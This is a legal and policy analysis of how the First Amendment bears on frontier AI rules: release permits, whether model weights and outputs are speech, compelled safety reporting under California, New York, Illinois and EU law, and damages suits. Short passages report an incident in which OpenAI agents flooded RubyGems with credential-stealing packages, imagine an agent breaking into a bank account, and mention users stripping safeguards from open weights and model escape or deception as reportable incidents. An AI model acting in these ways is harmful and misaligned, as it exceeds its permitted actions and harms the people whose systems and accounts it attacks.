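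A year earlier, the same court had upheld a rule closer to a permit. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, a company sold software that generated instructions for buying and selling currency futures, and advertised that customers should follow them without using their own judgment. The court allowed the commission to require the company to register, because the instructions worked more like commands to a machine than like an exchange of ideas.

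The most important recent cases involve Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for making guns with 3D printers. In 2015 it sued over federal export rules that kept the files offline. The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, citing the public interest in national security, and didn't decide whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people who were not licensed gun manufacturers. The company challenged that law too.

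Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had not provided enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. In April the court refused to rehear the case, according to Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically protects code that communicates something. The company claims that the Third Circuit's ruling conflicts with other appeals courts' approach.

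The New Jersey law punishes people after they distribute a file, so it isn't a permit requirement. But the ruling would make a permit requirement harder to challenge in the states the Third Circuit covers. A developer there would have to explain what its model expresses, and to whom, before a court would consider whether a permit law was a prior restraint.

### Whether model weights are speech

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that model weights are generally not speech because people don't use them to communicate with each other. Someone who knows a little Python can read the source code for a small model, but even an expert learns almost nothing by reading billions of weights. Their main use is to make a computer produce outputs. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies releasing them as conduct rather than speech.

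One argument for treating model weights as speech is that researchers can learn a lot by examining them with the right tools. Rozenshtein responds with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If every object people could learn about by examining it were speech, the First Amendment would apply to almost everything.

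Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A programmer might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, as someone might burn a flag. A restriction could also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government can't ban a video game because nobody reads its object code. But he adds that most people use models online without needing the weights, so restricting only the weights usually leaves them able to use AI.

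Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He treats a system's algorithms as instructions, which the government has more freedom to regulate, but he regards a language model's weights as data that represent a large collection of human speech. People chose what went into the collection and how much each part should count, much as an editor chooses articles for a newspaper.

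Paradis points out that people can't read the microscopic pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, but the First Amendment still protects the music or messages they carry. He also argues that speech doesn't need a definite meaning, because the Constitution protects instrumental music, which has none. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so he thinks its weights contain a point of view.

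Running a model is less like playing a CD than it first appears, because a CD reproduces the song that a musician recorded, whereas a model usually produces text that nobody has written before. Paradis acknowledges that a model transforms its data far more than ordinary compression does, but doubts that this matters under existing law. His argument works well against a law that dictates a model's politics but less well against one about biological weapons, because a developer that trains a model on chemistry and biology papers usually isn't trying to express support for such weapons.

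The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, applies the lesson of his case to AI. It opposed the export controls that the Trump administration placed on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. EFF argues that people need access to software tools to speak freely, and that export controls are especially easy to abuse when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. It accepts that real cybersecurity dangers may justify some limited regulation.

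Even if weights aren't speech, EFF's complaint about arbitrary controls is still persuasive, because a government that can withhold powerful writing and research tools can favour the people it likes. The comparison with Bernstein is less convincing on whether weights are speech, because he wanted other cryptographers to read his code, whereas few people download weights to read them. Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, goes further than EFF and says that developing software is generally protected expression unless someone intends to commit or help with a crime. So broad a rule is hard to reconcile with the Third Circuit's insistence on evidence that code is expressive.

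### Whether a model's outputs are speech

A company that offers its model only online doesn't release the weights. If it challenged a permit requirement, it would probably argue that the law restricts which outputs the model can give its users. Peter Salib, a law professor, anticipates this argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He thinks safety laws have to restrict some outputs, because nobody can predict what a model will do from its weights alone.

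Salib argues that an AI model's output has no speaker with First Amendment rights. A developer designs a general model to discuss almost anything, including subjects its engineers know nothing about and opinions they would reject. The model's answers are no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are a parent's. They aren't the user's speech either, since people usually ask questions to learn something they don't know. The model has no constitutional rights, and under existing law a company has speech rights only because of the people who belong to it.

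The argument about users seems too broad. Someone who asks a model to turn rough notes into a campaign speech, edits the result and delivers it is clearly speaking. Mark and Scher think courts would protect this use as amplified human speech. Salib's own analysis allows for such protection, because he accepts that outputs can be tools for producing speech. The government can regulate such tools under a less demanding test, as it regulates loudspeakers.

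People also have a right to hear speech from speakers who have no rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on this right and concludes that Americans may read AI outputs and judge them for themselves. Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to regulate what they hear from an AI. That standard comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak.

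*Lamont* seems the closer precedent for a chatbot that people use at home, because *Mandel* depended heavily on the government's broad power over immigration. But the postal law in *Lamont* singled out political publications by their message. A rule that stopped a model from helping someone build a weapon would be much easier to defend.

Barthold also argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its safeguards. He bases this on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's decisions about which posts to display as a form of editorial control. Developers do sometimes make such choices, for example when deciding how a model should discuss abortion. But it is harder to see an editorial choice in an ability that emerged during training and that the developer discovered only through testing.

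### How a permit law would fare under each answer

If a court decides that releasing a model is not speech at all, a permit law would very probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Officials would still have to follow due process and administrative law, and they couldn't refuse a permit to punish a developer for its opinions. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports a 2026 ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. That ruling didn't depend on whether model weights are speech.

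If the court instead treats a model as a tool for speech, or as partly expressive and partly functional, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the permit served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and didn't restrict speech much more than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield, applies this test to SB 1047 as it stood in 2024. They expected the bill to survive because courts have accepted much less serious aims than preventing mass casualties, such as preventing petty crime.

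They argue that a law could be constitutional even if it kept a model off the market for a long time. For example, if testers could always get a model to design a biological weapon, and its developer had no safeguard that reliably stopped them, the developer might have to shelve the model until safety research improved. They compare this with a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even if protesters can't burn effigies for a while. But the law would be unconstitutional if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set standards no developer could meet.

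Strict scrutiny, which is much harder to satisfy, applies if a model is pure speech or if the permit depends on the content of its outputs. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a permit law could still survive. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against helping terrorist organisations, even though the plaintiffs wanted only to teach such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher infer that courts might accept preventing future AI dangers, especially help with biological weapons, as a compelling interest, though some judges might find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

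*Holder* gives a permit law less support than some suggest, because it concerned a criminal law that punished people for what they did. That law required no permit, so the Court had no reason to apply the stricter rules on prior restraint. A permit law would also make every covered developer wait, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. A judge who considered all these models speech might well ask why the government couldn't allow their release and seek court orders against only the dangerous ones.

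Good procedures alone would not solve this problem. The censors in *Freedman* could lawfully ban only films that the First Amendment didn't protect, and the procedures were meant to keep them within that limit. Instructions given to knowingly help someone commit a crime may also lack protection, but a frontier model can produce a vast amount of lawful text too. If a model is speech, blocking the whole model because of a few dangerous answers looks somewhat like closing the newspaper in *Near* because of a few libellous articles.

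An agency could reduce the constitutional conflict by approving a version that refuses dangerous requests. This would work better for an online service, whose developer can also monitor attempts to bypass the safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so blocking publication may be the only restriction that works. The government might therefore find it easier to justify a complete block for open weights than for an online service, even though publishing weights looks more like publishing a book.

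Why an agency refuses a permit would matter as much as the legal category. Salib expects rules against deadly outputs to survive most easily, rules against false and deceptive outputs to need more careful drafting, and rules against racist outputs to face the greatest difficulty. Supporters of a release permit would therefore be wise to limit it to a few dangerous capabilities. If the agency could also refuse a model for misinformation or political bias, a court might strike down the law's weapons provisions along with the rest.

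Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a permit requirement based on dangerous capabilities. They have repeatedly let the government restrict code because of what it does, even when they accepted that the code was partly speech, and most model weights are much less readable than that code. Under that standard, a carefully limited permit law would probably survive. This prediction is far from certain, because the programs in those cases each had one function, whereas people use a language model to write essays as well as to attack computers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) comes from the same project as *Governing AI R&D*, and its publisher presents the analysis as a starting point.

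Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This would let legislators act before the question is settled. Under existing cases, those protections would include narrow grounds for refusal, a fixed deadline and a quick decision by a judge, with the government having to prove the danger. A law with these features would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny and at least some chance of surviving strict scrutiny.

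Such protections can make a review less reliable. An agency with 30 days to examine a frontier model may miss something it would have found in 60, and the evidence on drug approval suggests that reviewers can make worse decisions as a deadline approaches. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a longer review run alongside the developer's final safety tests.

Rules against prior restraint may also apply to demands that no statute authorises, but courts had little opportunity to apply them this way to AI in 2026. SAN noted that a lawsuit over the June export controls relied on the wording of export law and made no First Amendment claim. As of June, no court had ruled on whether model weights are speech, and in late October Vagle still called the question open.

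## Whether reporting duties and damages raise the same free-speech problem

A developer that has to file a report or pay damages can still release its model without anyone's permission, so neither rule is a prior restraint. But the First Amendment also limits when the government can make people speak, as reporting duties do, and when courts can make people pay damages for what they said. Both rules therefore still raise a free-speech problem, though supporters can argue that it is smaller than the one raised by prior restraint.

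### When the government can make a company speak

American courts usually treat a law that tells people what to say as a restriction on the content of their speech. They apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. They are more lenient about laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe two tests for these laws that are easier to pass in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

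The easiest test for a disclosure law to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those costs. Under this test, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably serves a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass it. A harder test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), is a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the disclosure directly advances its interest and goes no further than necessary.

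The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had made clinics that oppose abortion post notices about state services that included abortion. The Court struck down the requirement, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Lower courts have since found controversy in scientific disputes too. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, they have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about frontier AI, so a law that made every developer print a warning of catastrophe would probably fail. The state reporting laws are safer from this challenge because developers describe the risks in their own words.

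A company that writes its own report may still object to the questions it must answer. A California law required social media companies to report on how they dealt with subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked that requirement because it forced companies to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that the state could still require a company to publish its existing moderation policies. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same year, it blocked a duty to assess how online services might expose children to harmful content, because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful.

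### What a climate ruling means for AI reports

The closest guide to how courts would treat frontier AI reports is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a November 2026 decision by a divided Ninth Circuit panel on two California climate laws. SB 253 makes large companies report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, and was due to add emissions by their suppliers and customers in 2027. SB 261 would make companies report publicly on the financial risks they face from climate change.

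The court let the state keep collecting figures on companies' own emissions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated these figures as commercial speech because they were factual, concerned each company's own operations and mattered to investors. They applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

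The court found, however, that neither the supplier figures nor the risk reports were commercial speech, and that both requirements would probably fail strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The ruling is preliminary, and a trial could change the outcome. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he thought a company's emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

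By this reasoning, incident reporting is the easiest of the frontier developers' duties to defend. An incident report describes something that has already happened with the developer's own system, much as an emissions report describes last year's emissions. Deciding whether an event was serious enough to report takes some judgment, but legislators can reduce this by listing the reportable events, such as a death or the theft of a model's weights.

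A requirement to publish a safety framework is somewhat more open to a free-speech challenge. *X Corp.* suggests that the state can make a developer publish a framework that records its existing practices, and the largest developers had published frameworks before California required them. The requirement becomes harder to defend as the law dictates more of the framework's contents. A developer could object, for example, if it had to say how likely a catastrophe must be before it would cancel a release.

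The risk assessment is the most exposed to a free-speech challenge, because it requires a prediction on a question that divides experts. SB 261 probably failed for much the same reason. California could answer that a developer's assessment concerns its own product, whereas the climate reports also covered politics and public opinion. The state would have a good argument for the parts that report test results, because how often a model helped testers complete a step in making a virus is a fact, even if people disagree about what it implies. Legislators could make the law more durable by requiring those results and making any overall estimate of catastrophic risk optional.

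The court reasoned that SB 261 failed partly because California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies talk about climate risk. The equivalent for AI would be a direct safety requirement, which is more likely than a reporting duty to delay a release. A developer that defeated a reporting duty on these grounds might therefore encourage the legislature to pass a law the developer liked less.

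### Filing a report without publishing it

A state can reduce the conflict with free speech by having developers send reports to an agency that keeps them confidential, as several laws already require for some incident reports. Courts are generally more tolerant of confidential reporting. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings, partly because regulators were the only audience.

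Confidential filing doesn't remove the First Amendment problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California's attorney general the names of their major donors, although the state did not intend to publish them. The Ninth Circuit blocked the children's safety assessments in *NetChoice* even though they were also confidential. A filing duty is also more vulnerable to this objection if the agency can publish what it receives. Under the Oregon drug-price law that the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2025, companies report to the state, which may then put the information online, as PYMNTS noted.

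Secrecy also makes reports less useful in lawsuits, because an injured person can't see them unless a court orders the developer to produce them.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The main AI case on compelled disclosure concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The company argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

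CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, points out that removing certain material from the training data may be the best safeguard against a model helping with biological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. But they might not be able to tell from a high-level summary either, unless it described what the developer had filtered out.

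In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries would help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected xAI's claim that California's real aim was to eliminate bias, since nothing in the text required developers to discuss bias. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to pass, and thought it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than it needed to. He warned that xAI might still win at trial.

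xAI set out its free-speech argument more fully in a brief in another case, which challenges the Oregon drug-price law. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction. A company that is saying nothing isn't engaged in it, so a law that makes the company speak should face strict scrutiny. The brief warns that states could otherwise demand to know how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs.

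The Ninth Circuit had taken a broader view of commercial speech in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), where it put the Oregon reports in this category because they contained economic information about particular drugs on the market. xAI complained that this approach had no limit. The court has since set one in the climate ruling, where it used the same approach and still blocked two of the three disclosures. That ruling doesn't answer xAI's more basic point that a silent company isn't advertising anything. Accepting that point would exempt a developer from disclosing a danger simply because it had kept quiet about it, which seems a poor reason to give it more protection.

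At a hearing on November 18, 2026, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief, the Knight Institute urges the court to adopt a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products. Most of a frontier reporting law would probably survive that test.

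A broad victory for xAI could undermine the safety reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes opponents of the suit who think this is unlikely but serious enough to fight. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten the other laws less. In April 2026, xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026).

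The Supreme Court could change the rules for all of these laws. The drug companies have asked it to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for reporting requirements like Oregon's (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its view on whether to take the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, calls this a sign of interest, because the justices make such a request for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, but the request is unusual.

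If a developer wins one of these constitutional challenges, it can release its model without publishing the disputed report, so the public loses information but the release isn't delayed. The remaining risk to release schedules is confusion over whether a reporting law is in force. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer opposing xAI, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could make these laws pause and resume unpredictably.

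### When damages punish speech

The Supreme Court has limited damages for speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city commissioner over a civil rights advertisement that contained several errors. The Court overturned the award, reasoning that the fear of damages can silence critics at least as effectively as the fear of prosecution. A public official who sues for libel must now prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court also barred states from holding publishers strictly liable for defaming private citizens.

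These cases pose a difficulty for Gabriel Weil's proposal, because strict liability is hardest to reconcile with the First Amendment when the harm comes from words. *Gertz* concerned libel, not physical injury, so it doesn't settle the question, but courts have also protected publishers from liability when readers were injured.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the guide's information was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), another appeals court threw out damages over the death of a 14-year-old who had apparently imitated a dangerous practice described in a magazine.

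Publishers and broadcasters sometimes lose lawsuits over harm linked to what they publish or air. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. California's highest court upheld a negligence verdict against the station. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a killer had followed a manual for contract murderers, and a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the manual's publisher. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. No major AI developer intends that, so *Rice* gives only limited support to lawsuits over ordinary misuse of AI.

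In the panel discussion *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes a case close to *Winter*, in which a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. Volokh thinks the First Amendment protects AI output with the same exceptions as for human speech, so a developer could owe damages for libel. He leaves open whether the developer would be liable for the mushroom advice. *Winter* offers some support for the injured person's claim, because the judges contrasted the mushroom guide with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might resemble the charts.

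Volokh also observed in that 2024 discussion that worries about language models almost always concern the content of their output. This is less true now that models act as agents. If an agent breaks into a bank account, the account holder's complaint is about the intrusion, not about any idea the model expressed, so a damages award would raise little or no free-speech difficulty, even under strict liability. A suit over a model that explained how to make a weapon would raise more, especially if the developer was only careless and the criminal who used the explanation could have learned the same things from a library.

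### Garcia v. Character Technologies and claims about design

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of these arguments on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 following months of conversations with characters on the company's app. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit, citing cases in which courts had protected films, music and games from similar claims.

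In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Conway left the company free to raise the question again with more evidence, though people often cite her ruling as a holding that AI output isn't speech. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or appeals court ruling.

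Corbin Barthold argues in a paper on the right to read AI output, published by the think tank TechFreedom, that judges should protect what chatbots write. He compares the alarm about AI to earlier panics over new media, and expects most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, to fail strict scrutiny. Applied to damages, his argument would mean that a jury can't punish a developer just because jurors dislike what a chatbot told a willing user. This is a strong objection to a suit over a chatbot's political opinions, but a weaker one to a suit over a product that has endangered a child.

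The usual reply is that a claim about a product's design doesn't target ideas. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages or give them adequate ways to report problems. The company could have fixed such defects without removing any opinions, and Conway limited the product claims to defects in the app. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further, arguing that virtually no output from general models is protected speech because the models have no intention to communicate. They cite two other scholars' warning that treating output as speech would probably prevent courts from treating AI as a product. *Garcia* suggests that this fear is exaggerated, since a court can consider an age check separately from a conversation, whether or not it counts the conversation as speech.

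The distinction between design and ideas works less well for frontier models. Their most important safety feature is often training that makes them refuse dangerous requests, and a plaintiff who says a model should have refused is objecting to its answer. A court could still allow the claim where the answer gave specific help with a crime, but it might require proof that the developer knew of the danger. That requirement would give developers less reason to delay a release, because a developer that was only careless would owe no damages.

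| Rule | First Amendment test | How settled the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Release permit | Probably intermediate scrutiny if it depends on dangerous capabilities; strict scrutiny and prior-restraint rules if it depends on the content of speech | Open, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing a model is speech |
| Reporting duty | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* for facts about the developer's own product; probably strict scrutiny for contested judgments | Fairly clear for facts in the Ninth Circuit, unless the Supreme Court intervenes; unclear for risk assessments |
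| Damages | Little or no obstacle for an agent's harmful actions; possibly proof of fault, knowledge or intent when the harm comes from words | Well developed for books and newspapers; open for AI output |

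## Whether reporting laws have delayed model releases

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, so there is almost a year of releases to examine. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as do the first duties under Illinois's SB 315. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

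### What developers must do before and after a release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists simple items such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the safety document that leading developers already publish with a new model. No official has to read the report before the release, so the report causes a delay only if it is the last thing the developer finishes.

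Each large developer sets out in its own safety framework when a change to a model is big enough to need a new report, so Dean Ball's worry that developers change their models almost weekly matters less here than it might. A limited launch also needs a report, because giving a model to a few dozen business partners for their own use counts as a release, although giving it to outside testers does not.

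SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The duty to follow it is the one most likely to delay a model. If the developer has promised in its framework to have a particular safeguard in place before release and the safeguard isn't ready, releasing the model breaks the law. But the developer chooses what to promise and can change the framework later. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this lets a developer drop a promise that would delay a model, release the model the same day and publish the justification up to 30 days later, though it would risk an accusation that the old framework on its website was misleading.

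| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Can it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or notice | None | Statement filed and fee paid | Statement filed and fee paid | Notice within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold | Yes in New York and Illinois, if the filing or payment is missing |
| Safety plan or risk management | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | The same, from 2028 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, if a necessary safeguard isn't ready |
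| Report on the model | By release | By release | By release | Technical documents and a summary of training content | Yes, if unfinished |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay | No |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | No equivalent fixed schedule | No |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 | None | No |

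All three states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident could lead a company to postpone its next model, but the reporting deadline would not cause the delay.

### New York's abandoned ban

New York nearly passed a much stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or for an injunction. A judge could therefore have stopped a release before anyone was hurt, as under California's vetoed SB 1047.

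Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. It removed the ban and the injunction power and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

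The original law was to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it became law, and Davis Polk (2026) dates the governor's signature on the amendment to March 27. On a literal reading, the ban was in force for about a week, which is too short a time to tell whether it delayed any releases.

The final New York law still contains one formal barrier to release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, owners, offices and contacts, and lasts two years unless something material changes. Nobody assesses the model, so the statement isn't a release permit. An established developer will normally have filed long before a launch. A new entrant, or a company that has just changed hands, might have to delay a launch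 until its paperwork is done, though the fine for a missing statement is only $1,000 a day.

Illinois copied the filing requirement but made the statement annual. Its distinctive requirement is an audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that moved between the chambers, auditors check the company's compliance once a year instead of certifying each model, so a developer can release a model while an audit is under way. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both auditing experience and expertise in AI safety, at least at first. A shortage could delay audits, but it would delay a model only if the developer chose to hold it back until an auditor was free.

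### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Every developer has to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, with some exemptions for open models. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Because these duties cover safety as well as reporting, they can require more work before release than the American laws do. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market.

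The EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before its release. But the Commission can later ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which no American reporting law allows.

European law is not entirely clear about which incidents AI developers must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) explains that the Act defines a serious incident mainly by results such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If "property" means physical objects, a break-in to another company's computers may not qualify. The Commission reads the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package repository, with hundreds of packages,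 some built to steal passwords and other credentials.

American developers may have even less to report under SB 53. LawAI points out that they must report a stolen model or a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reporting takes developers little effort partly because the law covers so few incidents. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition, and LawAI wants it to include any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any escape from its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. Developers would then have more to report, but still only after an incident.

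### What compliance costs

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar duty, which never became a final rule. Developers of the largest models would have reported to the bureau every quarter on their training plans, security and safety tests. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Even if one company did all 5,000 hours, at $300 an hour, it would spend $1.5 million. That is 0.3% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, and less than 0.01% for one with $20 billion.

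Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission, estimated the cost of complying with a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. They found that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures to argue that a small business might have to spend up to €400,000 to deploy a single high-risk system. Some of the study's researchers replied that only a company with no quality system would face most of this cost. For a developer at the American revenue threshold, €400,000 would be about 0.1% of a year's sales.

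Neither estimate covers the most expensive work, which is testing the model and building safeguards. The major developers claimed to do much of this work before SB 53, so the law may have added little to what they spend on it. Latham & Watkins expects that developers ready for the California and New York laws won't have to spend significantly more to comply with the Illinois law until the audits begin.

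The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source AI, told IAPP that the 2025 version of the RAISE Act would distract staff from existing work on risks. It predicted that developers would probably not offer advanced models in New York. The objection about staff time is stronger than one about filing fees, because a company can easily hire more lawyers but has a limited number of people who understand its newest model. If the same few engineers must run the final safety tests and write the report, the report could delay a launch even though it costs almost nothing. But the Alliance made its prediction about a bill that still contained the ban, and the law that takes effect in January is much less demanding.

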